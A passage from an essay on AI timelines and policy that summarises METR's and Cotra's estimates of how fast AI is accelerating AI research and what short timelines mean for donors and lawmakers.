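In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself imply a particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Those interests usually favour a longer wait, so we can't assume that the delays in his analysis are the best overall.

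### How soon the choice may come

These decisions may come soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up research at one of the leading AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

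The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complicated work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

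Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Better models come partly from more computing power, so doubling the overall pace of progress may require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

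If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about AI that improves itself, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. A doubling over one year at one company is weak evidence about the exact date, but much stronger evidence against confidently assuming that decades remain.

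Existing safeguards may also react late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For a donor, a shorter timeline weakens the case for a century-long fund and strengthens the case for work that could be ready within a year or two. Examples include tests for whether a system is dangerous and agreements about who may halt its deployment and what would end the pause. If a short pause turned out to be worthwhile, this work would help both existing people and later generations.

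Lawmakers also need to time their expiry clauses differently. If a rule on AI comes up for renewal in ten years, that could be too late for anyone to change it. Lawmakers could require a new vote whenever AI passes an agreed level of capability, and also set a fixed date for a vote in case nobody reports that it has.
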